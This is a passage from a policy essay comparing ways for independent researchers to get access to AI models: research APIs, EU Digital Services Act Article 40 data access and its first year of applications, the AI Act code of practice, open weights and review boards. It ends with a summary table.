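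This is attractive mainly because the developer has to build most of it only once. Approving a request for token probabilities could then take a few clicks. Otherwise, an engineer may have to set up a special account, and the developer can plausibly say that nobody has time.

The developer could still monitor its critics' research unless an outside body held the logs. The API would also restrict researchers to the features its designers thought of. Someone with a new method for reading a model's internals may need to run custom code on the servers that hold the weights, which a fixed set of features wouldn't allow.

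A research API works well with a review board, because somebody has to decide who gets which features. Without independent review, the API would only make it easier for the developer to choose its own critics. The board could also tell the developer which missing feature had blocked the most good proposals.

### A legal right under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets approved researchers get non-public data from these companies to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. This is much stronger than a safe harbor or an API that a developer offers voluntarily, because the company must provide the data.

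*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed procedure. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, that was Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but its opinion isn't binding.

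Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. They must also need the data they ask for, use it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. They don't have to be based in the EU.

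The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the form of access. For example, it might require the company to send the researchers a copy of the data, or to let them work with it only in a secure environment. The 2022 board proposal let the developer choose the form of access.

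The company can ask the regulator to change the request on two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would create a significant weakness in its security or its protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to support its claim, and the regulator considers how likely and how serious the harm would be. Commercial concerns can lead to stricter conditions on access, but they don't justify an automatic refusal.

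Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the limit for this stage at 30 days. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can go to court. If every stage took the maximum time, the procedure would last nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits.

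Some details would be worth copying for AI even where the DSA doesn't apply. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data with suggested forms of access, but researchers can ask for data that aren't listed. The regulator publishes a summary of every request it sends. Companies can't restrict which analytical tools researchers use. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can end researchers' access if they stop meeting the conditions.

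### The first year of applications

On October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected them on February 19, 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions, as Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed*. The researchers hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator.

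Two members of that team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so they knew far more about it than most applicants would. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that applying is a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof than a grant application, and that researchers should involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They still support the system and accept much of the blame, partly because they applied before the regulators had published their guidance.

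By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but no researcher had obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

Reports from September conflict on whether anyone had gained access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on September 4 that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, noted from a conference talk on September 16 by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that regulators had approved no applications. AlgorithmWatch might have applied but not yet been approved,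 or Bruns's notes might have missed a recent decision. Either way, hardly anyone had obtained data through this legal right after more than ten months.

The delay arose because regulators were new to the work, had limited staff, and often went through several rounds of questions with applicants. Companies' objections weren't the main cause, since most applications hadn't reached the stage where companies can object. An AI access board with legal powers could easily face the same delays in its first year. It could reduce them by publishing a sample application before it opened.

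### What Article 40 could mean for ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

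The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and regulators and courts haven't decided how far the duties extend to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, and that training data and the way the model ranks its sources matter too. That seems reasonable, since the same model writes the answers either way.

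It's also unclear what researchers could ask for. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", and that companies prefer a narrow meaning, such as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Records of how OpenAI tested a new search feature would probably count, because the rules mention such tests. A request to fine-tune the model would be harder to defend, because the researcher would be asking to change the system rather than see information about it.

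The privacy researcher's request falls in between. She could ask to check a list of email addresses against the training data in a secure environment, and argue that memorized addresses threaten people's right to privacy. In the invented case, the developer refused the lookups because it feared copyright lawsuits. Under Article 40, OpenAI couldn't refuse for that reason unless it could show a significant threat to its security or confidential information. She would still have to connect the study to ChatGPT's search service.

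A separate part of Article 40 covers public data, which researchers at nonprofits can use without a regulator's approval. The Commission has already fined X for violating this provision. But the provision will probably help less with ChatGPT than with social media, because most chatbot conversations are private.

Regulators can consult experts who have no ties to the applicants or the company, and members of a review board could serve as those experts. A board would also be useful for models that Article 40 doesn't cover, such as those a company uses only internally.

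### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act regulates AI models directly, but it doesn't give researchers a right to apply for access. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their adversarial testing, meaning attempts to make the model misbehave. The requirement, as quoted by Longpre and colleagues, covers "internal and/or external" testing, so a developer can apparently meet it with its own staff. Developers submit this documentation to the authorities, not to researchers. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but it decides when to do so.

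The accompanying code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, which has applied since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 (METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*).

This chapter's commitments on outside research go further than the Act's. Signatories agree to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their riskier models after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish criteria for judging applications, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules of conduct much like those in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Developers need not give this access if they can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed.

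On paper, several leading developers have accepted both a safe harbor and some deeper access. But the safe harbor covers only the evaluators they choose to admit, not everyone with an account. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. A review board could fill this gap without new law by applying each developer's published criteria and reporting how many applicants it recommended and how many the developer admitted.

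### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to approve a study of that model. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version, and the developer can't read their prompts or suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that most outside safety testing used OpenAI's or Meta's models, and said Meta's were popular partly because researchers could run them on their own machines.

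Openly released weights are the best form of access for a scientist who wants to know how language models work in general. The largest models require expensive hardware, so researchers without much money may need help paying for computing. Licenses can also restrict how researchers use the models. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit, though such a term is much harder to enforce than an account suspension.

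Researchers can learn less from open weights about the closed models that most people use. A closed product includes filters, hidden instructions and monitoring that aren't part of another model's weights. The models themselves may also react differently. For example, training on insecure code had some of its strongest side effects in GPT-4o, so a study limited to open models could have underestimated them. Researchers also can't use open weights to check a developer's claims about its own unreleased model.

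Publishing the weights of the strongest closed models would solve this, but the developer couldn't undo it if the model proved dangerous. This is a poor trade if the only aim is to let a few hundred researchers study the model, because hosted access would serve most of them. The case for open release has to rest largely on its other benefits, such as letting businesses adapt a model cheaply.

A review board adds little once a model's weights are public, but it could still help researchers find out whether results from open models apply to closed ones. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model could send the board a finished test for it, and the board could ask each developer of a closed model to run the test and publish the result. The developers' own staff would run it, so no outsider would need special access. A developer that refused would stand out if its competitors had agreed.

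### Comparing the routes

The last row of the table describes the board proposed in 2022.

| Route | Who decides | Depth of access | Speed | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Nobody in advance; the company or an independent reviewer on appeal | Whatever the researcher already has | Immediate | Conduct rules; anyone who breaks them loses protection |
| Trusted intermediary | A university, public agency or nonprofit | Whatever the developer lets partners use | Possibly days or weeks | Traceable keys; the partner answers for misuse |
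| Research API | An independent reviewer, if the developer agrees | Could include token probabilities, fine-tuning and base models | Fast after approval, once someone has built it | Logs; the developer can close accounts |
| DSA Article 40 | A national regulator | Companies' internal data; unclear for models | 80 working days, or nearly eight months with objections | Vetting, secure environments, power to end access |
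| EU code of practice | The developer, using published criteria | Released models, including versions with few safeguards | Up to the developer | Selection of evaluators and conduct rules |
| Open weights | The developer, once for everybody | Everything the model computes, but often not its training data | Immediate | Almost none after release |
| Review board | The developer, after the board's advice | Whatever the developer agrees to | Probably weeks or months | Review of each project and its form of access |
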